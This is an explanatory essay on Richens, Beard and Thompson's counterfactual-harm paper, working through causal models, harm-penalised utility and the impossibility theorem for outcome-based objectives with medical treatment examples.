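# Can an AI agent avoid doing harm if its objective looks only at the effects of its actions? The argument of Richens, Beard and Thompson

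## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

Counterfactual harm measures how much worse off an action leaves a person than they would have been if the agent had acted differently. The measure comes from *Counterfactual harm*, a paper that Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson presented at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Most AI systems that choose actions do so by scoring outcomes. A program that recommends treatments might estimate how long patients survive on each one and pick the treatment with the highest average. Richens and colleagues argue that no score of this sort can make an agent reliably averse to harm. Whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on what would have happened to the same patient without it, and the frequencies of the outcomes don't determine that. They prove, roughly, that for any such score, the way actions lead to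 outcomes can change so that a top-scoring choice is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have done at least as well on average while harming people less. Retraining the agent on the new outcomes doesn't prevent this. They propose giving the agent a causal model, using it to compute the expected harm of each action, and subtracting a penalty for that harm from the action's score.

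The theorem shows that a bad change exists, not that one is likely, and an ordinary agent may behave well where its designers trained it. Richens and colleagues don't offer the penalty as a general cure for unsafe AI. They acknowledge that a harm-averse agent can still have a wrong model of the world or explore in dangerous ways.

### A pill and a placebo

Suppose half of the patients who take a pill for some disease recover and the other half die, and the same is true of patients who take a placebo. Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y_1 is what happens if they take the pill, and Y_0 is what happens if they take the placebo. Each outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if they die. Nobody ever observes both outcomes in one patient, because each patient takes either the pill or the placebo.

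A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Patients are assigned the pill by coin flip, so those who get it are a fair sample of everyone, and their recovery rate estimates what the rate would be if everyone took it. The interventional distribution of an action a, written P(Y_a), is the distribution of outcomes if a is taken. Here the two interventional distributions are the same, with P(Y_1 = 1) = P(Y_0 = 1) = 0.5.

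The trial result doesn't show whether the pill does anything, because it fits many different mixtures of the four possible kinds of patient. The table gives three of these mixtures.

| Kind of patient | Pill affects nobody | The two outcomes are unrelated | Pill saves half and harms half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Dies either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Recovers only on the pill | 0% | 25% | 50% |
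| Recovers only on the placebo | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Each column is a coupling, a joint distribution of a person's potential outcomes. The trial determines only the overall recovery rates, which are 50% on the pill and 50% on the placebo. Both figures include the people who would recover either way, so the share who recover only on the pill must equal the share who recover only on the placebo. The pill therefore saves exactly as many people as it harms, but that number can be anything from none to half of all patients. Enrolling more patients would make the two estimates of 50% more precise but would not narrow the range of possible couplings.

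*Personalized Decision Making* (2022) has a version of the example in which 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. This result fits both a drug that does nothing to anyone and a drug that saves 10% of the population and kills another 10%. The paper grants that a policy maker may regard the two as equivalent. One could say the same of a patient who can't find out which kind of patient they are, because their risk of death is 10% in both cases, with or without the drug. Anyone who thinks the difference should matter to a decision therefore needs to give a reason, and the whole value of harm aversion depends on whether there is a good one.

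The gap also appears when outcomes vary by degree. Côté and Wang (2026), in *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments*, take four untreated subjects with readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and four treated subjects with readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The treatment may have raised everyone's reading by 1, or it may have left three people's readings unchanged and raised the fourth's from 1 to 5. The average effect is 1 in both cases. If the readings measured an antidepressant's side effect on blood pressure, Côté and Wang think a physician would probably prescribe the drug in the first case and avoid it in the second.

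Measuring more about the patients can narrow down the coupling, sometimes to a single possibility. If carriers of a certain gene recovered only on the pill and everyone else recovered only on the placebo, a trial that recorded the gene would find that every carrier on the pill recovered and every carrier on the placebo died, with the reverse for everyone else. Only the third column would fit those results. More generally, as *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) explains, the coupling can be recovered if the two potential outcomes are independent once the value of some measured variable is known. But for many causal models no such variable can exist. If the outcome includes an unobserved noise term that is the same whichever treatment the patient gets, that noise makes the two potential outcomes depend on each other in a way that no trial shows.

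### How a causal model fills the gap

A structural causal model defines each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, and gives the noise a probability distribution. The noise represents everything about the patient and the circumstances that the model doesn't describe explicitly. To predict the effect of an action, one fixes the action's value instead of computing it from its causes, keeps the other functions unchanged, and computes the outcome for each value of the noise.

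Two models of the pill show what this adds. In both, the noise e is a fair coin that lands 1 or 0. In the first, the outcome is y = e whatever the patient takes. In the second, y = e on the pill and y = 1 − e on the placebo. Both models give a 50% recovery rate on either treatment, so a trial can't tell them apart. If a patient took the pill and died, e must have been 0 in both models. If we keep e = 0 and switch the action to the placebo, the first model gives y = 0, so the patient would have died anyway, and the second gives y = 1, so the patient would have lived. The first model produces the column in which the pill affects nobody, and the second produces the column in which it harms half. Since the same noise feeds into the outcome under every action, a structural causal model always determines the coupling as well as the interventional distributions.

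Writing down a model doesn't make it true. Someone has to know, or assume, that the noise enters in one way and not the other. Richens and colleagues derive their results by assuming that the agent knows the model, which they concede is unlikely in complex domains. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) write that arriving at a reasonable and fully specified model is "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. They make an exception for parts of physics and molecular biology, where scientists work out the mechanisms.

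The theory of causation has a standard way to distinguish the trial's question from the patient's question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers, which he matches with seeing, doing and imagining. Associational questions are about what one variable reveals about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Interventional questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as "Will my headache go away if I take aspirin?" Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds.

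Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", information from a lower layer does not determine the answers at a higher one. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, turn this into a test. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the separate distributions of the potential outcomes, as the average effect of a treatment does, and randomisation is enough to identify it. A quantity that depends on the joint distribution, such as the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, is counterfactual, and randomisation alone is not enough to identify it. Wu and Wang also caution that a counterfactual quantity need not improve a decision if the separate distributions already contain what the decision maker wants to know.

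Ordinary machine learning mostly belongs to the lower two layers. The version of the hierarchy in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised learning under "seeing" and multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying actions and recording the payoffs, under "doing". A minority think that the top layer, counterfactual reasoning, isn't legitimate at all. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about whether counterfactual claims mean anything.

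### What counts as harm

Richens and colleagues use a definition of harm from philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. If the pill affects nobody, it harms nobody on this account, even though half of those who take it die. If it saves half of them and kills the other half, every death among them is a harm.

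They start here partly because the account is the most widely accepted one. *The worse than nothing account of harm* (2025), a paper about one of its rivals, still describes it as the most popular. The account is also easy to express mathematically. A causal model represents what would have happened, and a number represents how well off the person is. The rivals are harder to express this way. Some philosophers say that to harm someone is to cause them pain, disease, death or some other bad state. Richens and colleagues object that formal accounts of "cause" themselves rest on counterfactual comparisons, so this definition only hides the comparison. It also misses people who lose something without ending up badly off, such as a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. On another view, harm is the loss of some good. That covers the lottery winner, but it can't distinguish a death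 the doctor caused from one the disease caused, which is the distinction Richens and colleagues want. They appeal to the medical principle "first, do no harm", on which a doctor's duty not to harm patients outranks the duty to benefit them, so a doctor who accepts it has a reason to care which column of the table is true.

The account has well-known problems, and Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) already listed five serious objections. Perhaps the most important is preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, so the account implies that she didn't harm him, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer with a variant of their measure that follows only chosen causal paths. If we hold fixed what Eve actually did, which was nothing,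 Bob would have kept his clubs without Alice's theft, so the theft harmed him directly. This gives the right result, but Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to whoever asks the question. That person must also choose the default action, the alternative against which harm is measured, which for a medicine is often no treatment.

Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Structural causal models rule this out, because once the noise has a value, every action has a definite outcome. If Wingårdh is right, the models may not describe real patients, even if their mathematics is sound.

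### The patient's utility and the agent's objective

To say how much better off someone would have been, the paper uses a utility function U(a, x, y), a number for how much the person likely to be harmed values outcome y after action a in context x. The context is whatever the agent knows beforehand, such as a medical history. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

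E[U | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) · U(a, x, y)

If patients care only about survival, U is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the pill and the placebo both have an expected utility of 0.5 in every column of the table. An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility is therefore indifferent between a placebo and a pill that kills half of the people who take it, even though everyone it kills would have lived on the placebo.

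The agent doesn't have to maximise U, because its designers choose its objective, which the paper writes as the expected value of a function J(a, x, y). J might be a reward, a loss, or a model of what human reviewers approve of, and the agent may have no information about U. The agent acts on J, while U determines whether it did harm. The designers could, for example, subtract 0.1 from U whenever the agent gives the pill, and use the result as J. The pill then scores 0.4 against the placebo's 0.5, so the agent never gives the pill and never harms anyone with it. But it also avoids the pill in the column where the pill is harmless, because the pill's score is the same in every column. With one pill and one placebo, this doesn't lower the recovery rate, which is 50% either way, though in the second and third columns some patients die whom the pill would have saved. The theorem concerns agents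 with more actions to choose from, where the safe choice in one population can be harmful in another.

Richens and colleagues call objectives of this form "factual", which can mislead because the word suggests records of what happened. Such records belong to the bottom layer of Pearl's hierarchy, and the formula does use P(y | a, x), the frequency of an outcome among people who in fact received action a. But these frequencies can be a very poor guide to what an action does. Suppose the pill does nothing, mild cases always recover, severe cases always die, and doctors give the pill only to the severe cases. In the records, everyone on the pill dies and everyone else recovers. In a trial where half the patients are mild cases, 50% would recover in each arm. The results differ because severity affects both who gets the pill and who recovers, and x doesn't include it.

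The paper assumes no such hidden common causes. Under that assumption P(y | a, x) equals the interventional distribution given x, so "factual" here means "interventional". An interventional objective is any rule that scores actions using only their interventional distributions. This term is slightly broader than the paper's formula because it includes rules that subtract a penalty for variance. The paper calls those rules factual too, although a variance is not the average of any fixed J. The assumption favours the agents that the paper criticises, because it in effect gives them the results of a perfect trial of every action for every kind of patient they can distinguish. Those results still do not include the coupling.

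## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues open their paper with an example of two treatments that have the same survival rate. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With treatment 1, the 60% who are cured survive and so do half of the other 40%, so both treatments have a survival rate of 80%.

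An agent that scores treatments only by how many patients live therefore can't tell these two apart, though recording the cause of each death would help in this case. Richens and colleagues say that doctors "systematically favour treatment 1" because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

The paper cites no study for this claim about doctors, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action, even when inaction does more harm. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes the bias as robust in medical decisions. However, in the interviews for *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave about three times as much weight to regret over failing to treat a sick patient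 as to regret over treating someone who didn't need it. They may simply think untreated tuberculosis is worse than unnecessary drugs. Neither finding concerns a choice between two treatments with equal survival, so it is plausible but not established that doctors prefer treatment 1. The argument doesn't require them to, as long as there is a good reason to prefer treatment 1.

### Three hidden traits

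To say who would have lived without treatment, we need a causal model. Richens and colleagues build one in an appendix from three traits that the doctor can't observe:

- Half of the patients are robust to the disease, and recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

The traits are independent, so robust patients are as likely as others to be allergic. Together, the traits are the model's noise term. Without treatment, patients live if they are robust. On treatment 1, they live if they are robust or not resistant. On treatment 2, they live if they are not allergic.

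The table shows what this means for 100 typical patients. It doesn't divide the robust patients by resistance, because they survive on treatment 1 either way.

| Kind of patient | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | lives | lives | lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | lives | lives | dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | dies | lives | lives |
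| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | dies | dies | dies |

Twenty patients die on each treatment. On treatment 1, they are the groups of 16 and 4 in the last two rows, who would all have died untreated. So treatment 1 harms nobody, if we measure harm against no treatment. On treatment 2, the twenty who die are the allergic patients. Ten of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 10 in 100, or 0.1.

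This means that treatment 2 kills twenty patients but harms only ten. On the counterfactual comparative account, the treatment left the other ten no worse off, because they would have died of the disease anyway. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead put the harm of treatment 2 at 20%. They argue that the treatment can only kill a patient by acting before the disease does, so it causes all twenty deaths. The disease plays the same role here as the second thief in the example of the stolen golf clubs.

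### The formulas for harm and benefit

Counting works here because each patient either lives or dies. The general definition has to cover outcomes that vary by degree, and it also has to cover cases where we have seen the outcome and want to know how much harm the action did. Write ā for the default action, which here is no treatment. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

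h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y* runs over the outcomes that the person might have had under the default action. For each one we take the utility they would have had, subtract the utility they actually had, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. Then we average, weighting each y* by its probability given everything we have observed, including the actual outcome. The benefit has the same form with the subtraction reversed:

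b(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*)}

Suppose a patient dies on treatment 2. We can infer that they were allergic, but we learn nothing about whether they were robust, so the chance that they would have lived untreated is still one half. With U equal to 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0.5. The actual harm was 1 if they would have lived untreated and 0 if they would have died anyway. If a patient dies on treatment 1, we can infer that they were resistant and not robust. They would certainly have died untreated, so the harm is 0.

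An agent that has yet to choose doesn't know the outcome, so it averages the harm over the possible outcomes:

E[h | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y)

For treatment 2 this gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, which matches the count from the table. Of the 80 patients who survive on treatment 1, 30 would have died untreated, so its expected benefit is 0.3. Of the 80 who survive on treatment 2, 40 would have died untreated, so its expected benefit is 0.4.

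We can get every part of these formulas from a perfect trial except P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y), because that probability depends on the coupling.

### Why expected utility leaves harm out

Treatment 2 does more good than treatment 1 as well as more harm, and the two differences are equal. This is no accident. The first theorem in the paper says that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm:

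E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

To prove this, let u be one person's utility under action a and v their utility under the default. If u is larger, the benefit to this person is u − v and the harm is 0. If v is larger, the benefit is 0 and the harm is v − u. If u and v are equal, the benefit and the harm are both 0. In every case, the benefit minus the harm is u − v.

Across everyone in context x, the average of u − v is the average of u minus the average of v, however u and v are related. The average of u depends only on the distribution of outcomes under a, and the average of v only on the distribution under ā. Since the paper assumes no hidden common causes, these averages are E[U | a, x] and E[U | ā, x], which completes the proof.

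In the example, both treatments raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. By the theorem, this gain of 0.3 equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. When the only outcomes are life and death, the theorem reduces to a simpler equality, in which the average effect of a treatment is the probability that it saves a patient minus the probability that it kills one who would have lived. Beckers and colleagues trace this equality through a debate about precision medicine.

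The coupling affects the benefit and the harm but not the difference between them, and an agent that maximises expected utility responds only to that difference. If one action has K more expected benefit than another and also K more expected harm, the agent is indifferent between them, whatever K is. Here K is 0.1, because in every hundred patients treatment 2 rescues ten more from the disease than treatment 1 does, but kills ten who would have recovered without treatment.

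A slight improvement in treatment 2 is enough to break the tie. If it cured 81% of patients and killed 19%, the agent would strictly prefer it to treatment 1, even though out of every 100 patients treated it would still kill an average of 9.5 who would have lived untreated.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that ordinary utility functions, which depend only on the action, the context and the actual outcome, always produce this kind of indifference. They consider preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory but may also depend on what would have happened under other actions. An ordinary utility function can represent such preferences if and only if they do not depend on what would have happened. An agent with an ordinary utility function is therefore indifferent, for example, to whether the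 patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it.

### Adding a penalty for harm

The theorem also suggests a remedy. If expected utility already contains benefit and harm with equal weights, we can give harm a larger weight. Richens and colleagues do this by replacing U with the harm-penalised utility

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

where λ, the harm aversion, is a number that the designer chooses. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary utility maximiser. A positive λ makes it willing to give up some expected utility for a large enough reduction in harm. A negative λ would make it seek harm out, at some cost in utility.

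The three options then compare as follows.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm-penalised utility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Treatment 1 has the higher score for any λ above zero. More generally, if one action has at least as much expected utility as another and less expected harm, it has the higher score. So an agent with a positive λ and a correct model never picks an action that is needlessly harmful in this sense.

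When there is a real trade-off, the size of λ matters. Substituting the theorem into the expected score gives

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) · E[h | a, x]

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks actions by benefit minus (1 + λ) times harm. It accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. The rate is 1 + λ rather than λ because a patient's death already lowers U before the penalty is applied. With λ = 1, the agent accepts one more death among patients who would have lived untreated only if it saves at least two more who would have died.

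The improved version of treatment 2 has 0.105 more benefit and 0.095 more harm than treatment 1, a ratio of about 1.105. So an agent with λ below about 0.105 chooses it. An agent with a higher λ stays with treatment 1, and one more patient in every hundred dies as a result.

If treatment 1 didn't exist, the choice would be between the original treatment 2 and no treatment, which scores 0.5. Treatment 2 saves four patients for every one it harms, a net gain of three, so it scores below 0.5 only when λ exceeds 3. This threshold is the gain in survival, 0.3, divided by the harm, 0.1. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, give a break-even value of the same kind, but they divide by an upper bound on the harm.

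The mathematics doesn't determine what λ should be. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes an experiment by the psychologists Ritov and Baron that can give a feel for it. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but whose side effects kill between 0 and 10 in 10,000. They say at which death rates from side effects they would vaccinate their own child.

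If not vaccinating is the default, and we ignore the very few children who would die either way, the vaccine's expected benefit is about 10 in 10,000 and its expected harm is the number it kills per 10,000. Parents who follow the harm-penalised utility vaccinate if 10 is greater than (1 + λ) times that number. Their λ is at least 1 if they refuse a vaccine that kills 5, and at least 9 if they refuse one that kills even 1.

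Many people refuse vaccines that are safer than the disease, so in this sense they have a positive λ. The psychologists who study these refusals call them a bias, which suggests they regard the refusals as mistakes. But Richens and colleagues see the same kind of preference in doctors as an ethical principle. The formula can represent the preference on either view, and we can't use it to decide which view is right.

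### What the example assumes

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the traits are independent. The most important part of that assumption is that allergic patients are as likely as others to be robust, and no trial of survival rates could check it. Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if all the allergic patients were robust, and nobody if none of them were. Its survival rate would be 80% in both cases, and the rates for treatment 1 and for no treatment wouldn't change either.

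The assumption that robustness and resistance are independent is different, because a trial could show that it was false. If every resistant patient were robust, nobody would die on treatment 1, and if no resistant patient were robust, 40% would. If the two traits are unrelated, we should expect 80% of patients to survive. The harm of treatment 1 is zero in all these cases, because in the model it either cures patients or leaves them as they were. That is knowledge about how the drug works, which we can't get from survival rates alone.

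The example also assumes that the doctor can't tell which patients have which traits. With a test for the allergy, the doctor could give treatment 2 to the 80 patients who would survive it and treatment 1 to the other 20, of whom 16 would live. Survival would rise to 96%, and no one would be harmed. In the paper's notation, the test result would be part of the context x, and an ordinary utility maximiser would choose this policy even without a penalty for harm. A harm-averse agent chooses differently from a utility maximiser only when neither can tell in advance which patients a treatment will hurt.

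Treatment 1 counts as perfectly harmless because these patients value only survival. Suppose instead that it causes nausea, which every patient rates as a loss of 0.05. It then slightly harms the 70 patients whose survival it doesn't affect, so its expected harm is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The 30 patients it saves each gain 0.95, so its expected benefit is 0.285. The theorem still holds, because benefit minus harm is 0.285 − 0.035 = 0.25, which equals the rise in expected utility from 0.5 to 0.75. But if treatment 2 doesn't cause nausea, an agent no longer prefers treatment 1 for every positive λ, only for λ above about 0.77.

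All the harm figures in this example use no treatment as the default action. If treatment 2 were the default instead, treatment 1 would harm 16 of every 100 patients, because they die on it but would have lived on treatment 2.

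## Two populations that no trial can tell apart: the impossibility proof

A doctor who gives treatment 2 when treatment 1 is available harms people for nothing, because the two treatments have the same survival rate and treatment 1 harms nobody. Richens and colleagues turn this thought into a definition. An action a is strictly harmful in context x if there is another action a′ with

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x]

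An action is strictly harmful if some alternative is at least as good for the person on average and does less harm. This definition doesn't mention λ, the weight given to harm, so people who disagree about that weight can still agree on which actions are strictly harmful.

A policy, which may choose between actions at random, is strictly harmful if it gives a strictly harmful action any probability above zero. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment (for a doctor, a population of patients) if at least one policy that maximises it is strictly harmful. The two treatments tie on survival, so survival is a strictly harmful objective here because giving treatment 2 is an optimal policy, even though giving treatment 1 is also optimal.

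The harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful for any λ above zero, whatever the environment, utility function or default action. This is Theorem 2 in the paper. The proof is that if a′ has at least as much expected utility as a and less expected harm, then E[U | a′, x] − λE[h | a′, x] is greater than E[U | a, x] − λE[h | a, x], so a doesn't maximise expected harm-penalised utility.

### What may change after training

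Richens and colleagues want agents to stay safe under outcome shifts, which are changes in how outcomes arise from actions. In a structural causal model, an outcome shift changes the function that produces the outcome, the distribution of the outcome's noise, or both. The available actions and the patient's utility function stay the same. A hospital may go through an outcome shift when it starts to admit a different group of patients, and it does go through one when somebody swaps the labels on two bottles of medicine. The agent can retrain on data from the new environment, but its designers cannot rewrite the objective.

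The definition puts no limit on the size of a shift, so the new environment can have any outcome distributions and any coupling. This makes it easier to prove that a bad shift exists, but makes that result less alarming.

The results need one assumption about the patient's utility. U is outcome dependent for a set of actions if, for any two different actions a_i and a_j in the set,

max_y U(a_i, x, y) > min_y U(a_j, x, y)

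The condition is that the best outcome of either action is better than the worst outcome of the other. This holds for patients who care mainly about survival, but not for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. When the condition fails, one action is at least as good as the other whatever happens, so no data is needed to choose between them.

Theorem 3 is about an agent that maximises the expected value of the patient's own utility, U. If U is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, then there is an outcome shift after which U is a strictly harmful objective. For example, if the shift leads to the population where the pill saves half of the patients and kills the other half, the agent is still indifferent between the pill and the placebo, but giving the pill is strictly harmful when the placebo is the default. The general proof likewise uses outcome distributions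 that give the two actions equal expected utility, and a coupling under which the non-default action harms someone.

An agent could avoid this trap by choosing the default whenever there is a tie. Designers could also replace U with a more cautious objective J. Theorem 4 is supposed to rule out all such fixes. If U is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for any factual objective J, there is an outcome shift after which J is strictly harmful.

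### Populations A and B

The core of Theorem 4 fits into two small tables. Take 100 patients, of whom 50 would live untreated and 80 would live on a certain treatment. If the treatment harms nobody, the patients divide like this:

| | Lives on the treatment | Dies on the treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Dies untreated | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

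If it harms ten of them, they divide like this:

| | Lives on the treatment | Dies on the treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Dies untreated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two populations have the same totals, and a trial can estimate only the totals. Given the totals, any one of the four inner cells determines the other three. If h patients would live untreated but die on the treatment, then 50 − h live either way, 30 + h live only on the treatment, and 20 − h die either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 20.

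In population A, the one with the three hidden traits, treatment 1 follows the harmless table and treatment 2 follows the harmful one. In population B, the treatments swap tables. Population B is possible because swapping the labels on the two drugs turns A into B. In both populations, survival rates in a trial are 50% without treatment and 80% on each drug.

An interventional objective therefore gives every action the same score in populations A and B. If treatment 1 scores highest, the agent gives it in population B, where it is strictly harmful because treatment 2 saves just as many people there and harms nobody. If treatment 2 scores highest, the agent does the same kind of needless harm in population A. If the two treatments tie for the highest score, the objective is strictly harmful in both populations.

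Designers who know that treatment 2 kills allergic patients might build this into J. Richens and colleagues consider a J that counts a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. An agent with this J rightly gives treatment 1 in population A. It also gives treatment 1 in population B, where ten patients in every hundred then die who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues stress that the result holds for agents even if "they are allowed to re-train". Retraining doesn't help here because the survival data from B are the same as the data from A.

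Doctors could tell these two populations apart with better records, but the general problem would remain. If they noted which deaths followed an allergic reaction, they would find those deaths under treatment 2 in A and under treatment 1 in B. But the outcome y can include everything the doctors record, and the same argument then applies to the longer record. For example, in another pair of populations, every death on either drug has the same recorded cause, and the drugs again differ only in whom they kill.

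### The construction for other utility functions

Populations A and B are enough for the proof if patients care only about survival. For other utility functions, Richens and colleagues begin with an environment in which the potential outcomes are independent. They give each action its own noise variable and set the action's outcome equal to it. Knowing a person's outcome under one action then doesn't help predict their outcome under another. Because the noise variables can have any distributions, this construction can produce every set of interventional distributions.

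Richens and colleagues next restrict each action to two possible outcomes, the best and the worst for that action according to U, which they label 1 and 0. Pairing each action with the default gives a two-by-two table like those above, but with probabilities instead of counts. They then add a number φ to the two cells in which the labels match and subtract φ from the two in which they differ. Each row and each column gains φ once and loses it once, so the totals don't change.

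In the second table above, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, because 80% of patients survive with the treatment whether or not they would have lived untreated. Adding φ = 0.1 gives the table in which the treatment harms no one. With φ = −0.1, the treatment harms 20 patients instead of 10.

For a general U, let Δ_ij be the loss to a person who would have had outcome i under the default and has outcome j under the action, or zero if they lose nothing. The change in expected harm is then

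φ · (Δ_00 + Δ_11 − Δ_10 − Δ_01)

For patients who care only about survival, Δ_10 is 1 and the others are 0. The bracket is −1, so a positive φ lowers the harm, as it does in the tables. Richens and colleagues make a sign error here. They correctly derive that Δ_01 is zero and that Δ_00 + Δ_11 is less than Δ_10, which makes the bracket negative, but they conclude that it is positive. This swaps the labels of two environments, the one where the action is more harmful than in the independent case and the one where it is less harmful. The result still holds because the proof only needs one of each.

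Richens and colleagues choose outcome distributions that give the default and two treatments the same expected utility. If the treatments are equally harmful in the independent environment, a small change in φ for treatment 1 makes it either slightly more or slightly less harmful than treatment 2. The objective gives the same scores in either case, so an agent that must choose between the treatments makes a strictly harmful choice in one of the two environments.

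If one treatment starts out more harmful than the other, a small φ may not be enough to reverse their order. The proof therefore mixes the more harmful treatment with the default. Suppose half of patients survive untreated and half survive on treatment 2, while treatment 1 causes nausea, which patients rate as a loss of 0.05. Treatment 1 then needs a survival rate of 55% to match treatment 2's expected utility of 0.5. When the potential outcomes are independent, the expected harm is 0.25 for treatment 2 and about 0.261 for treatment 1. An agent that gives treatment 1 with a probability of about 96%, and otherwise gives nothing, reduces the expected harm to 0.25. The mixture still has an expected utility of 0.5, because both treatment 1 and no treatment do. A small φ in one direction or the other now makes the mixture more or less harmful than treatment 2.

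The argument works for any rule whose scores depend only on the interventional distributions, even if the score isn't the expected value of some J, because those distributions are the same in all the environments that the proof compares. Such rules include a penalty for variance, a reward model that scores actions and their outcomes, and a penalty for the worst harm consistent with the trial results.

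### An agent that never treats anyone

Theorem 4 is stated for every factual objective, but a simple one is an exception. Let J be 1 if the agent takes the default action and 0 otherwise, whatever the outcome. J is a fixed function of a, x and y, so it fits the paper's definition of a factual objective. An agent that maximises J always takes the default action. Richens and colleagues prove that this action has zero expected harm in every environment, because the formula compares each person's outcome with itself. Harm is never negative, so no other action can have less expected harm. The default action is therefore never strictly harmful, and neither is J.

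The proof removes the default from the agent's choices, so it doesn't cover this J. When the treatments are unequally harmful, it explicitly restricts the agent to treatment 2 and the mixture of treatment 1 with the default. When they are equally harmful, it assumes the agent must rank one treatment above the other, which leaves out an agent that ranks the default above both. An outcome shift changes the outcomes of actions but doesn't remove any actions, so the theorem as stated needs an extra condition.

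Richens and colleagues don't discuss this exception. In the environments their proof constructs, refusal would even be sensible, since the default has the same expected utility as the two treatments and harms nobody. Refusal lowers expected utility only in populations where the treatments do some good, like A and B.

A weaker claim does hold there. An agent whose rule depends only on the interventional distributions must either give a treatment without knowing whether it is the harmful one or forgo 30 survivors per hundred patients. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities with which the agent gives treatments 1 and 2. Its rule produces the same p_1 and p_2 in both populations. Any p_1 above zero makes the policy strictly harmful in population B, and any p_2 above zero makes it strictly harmful in population A. Only giving neither treatment is safe in both, and then 50 patients in every hundred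 survive instead of 80. This argument isn't in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions and the two tables.

Richens and colleagues write that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The dilemma supports this only for agents willing to treat people in populations like A and B. I think any useful agent is willing, so the guarantee applies to useful agents but not to all agents.

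The harm risked by choosing blindly depends on the survival rates. Suppose 99% of patients survive with either treatment, while half would die untreated. Each treatment could then harm between 0% and 1% of patients, so the dilemma remains. To be certain of never doing needless harm, the agent would have to refuse both treatments, even though each saves 49 more patients in every hundred than no treatment and harms at most one. Very few people would want that. Avoiding strictly harmful actions is a demanding standard when nobody knows the coupling, and breaking it can be the better choice.

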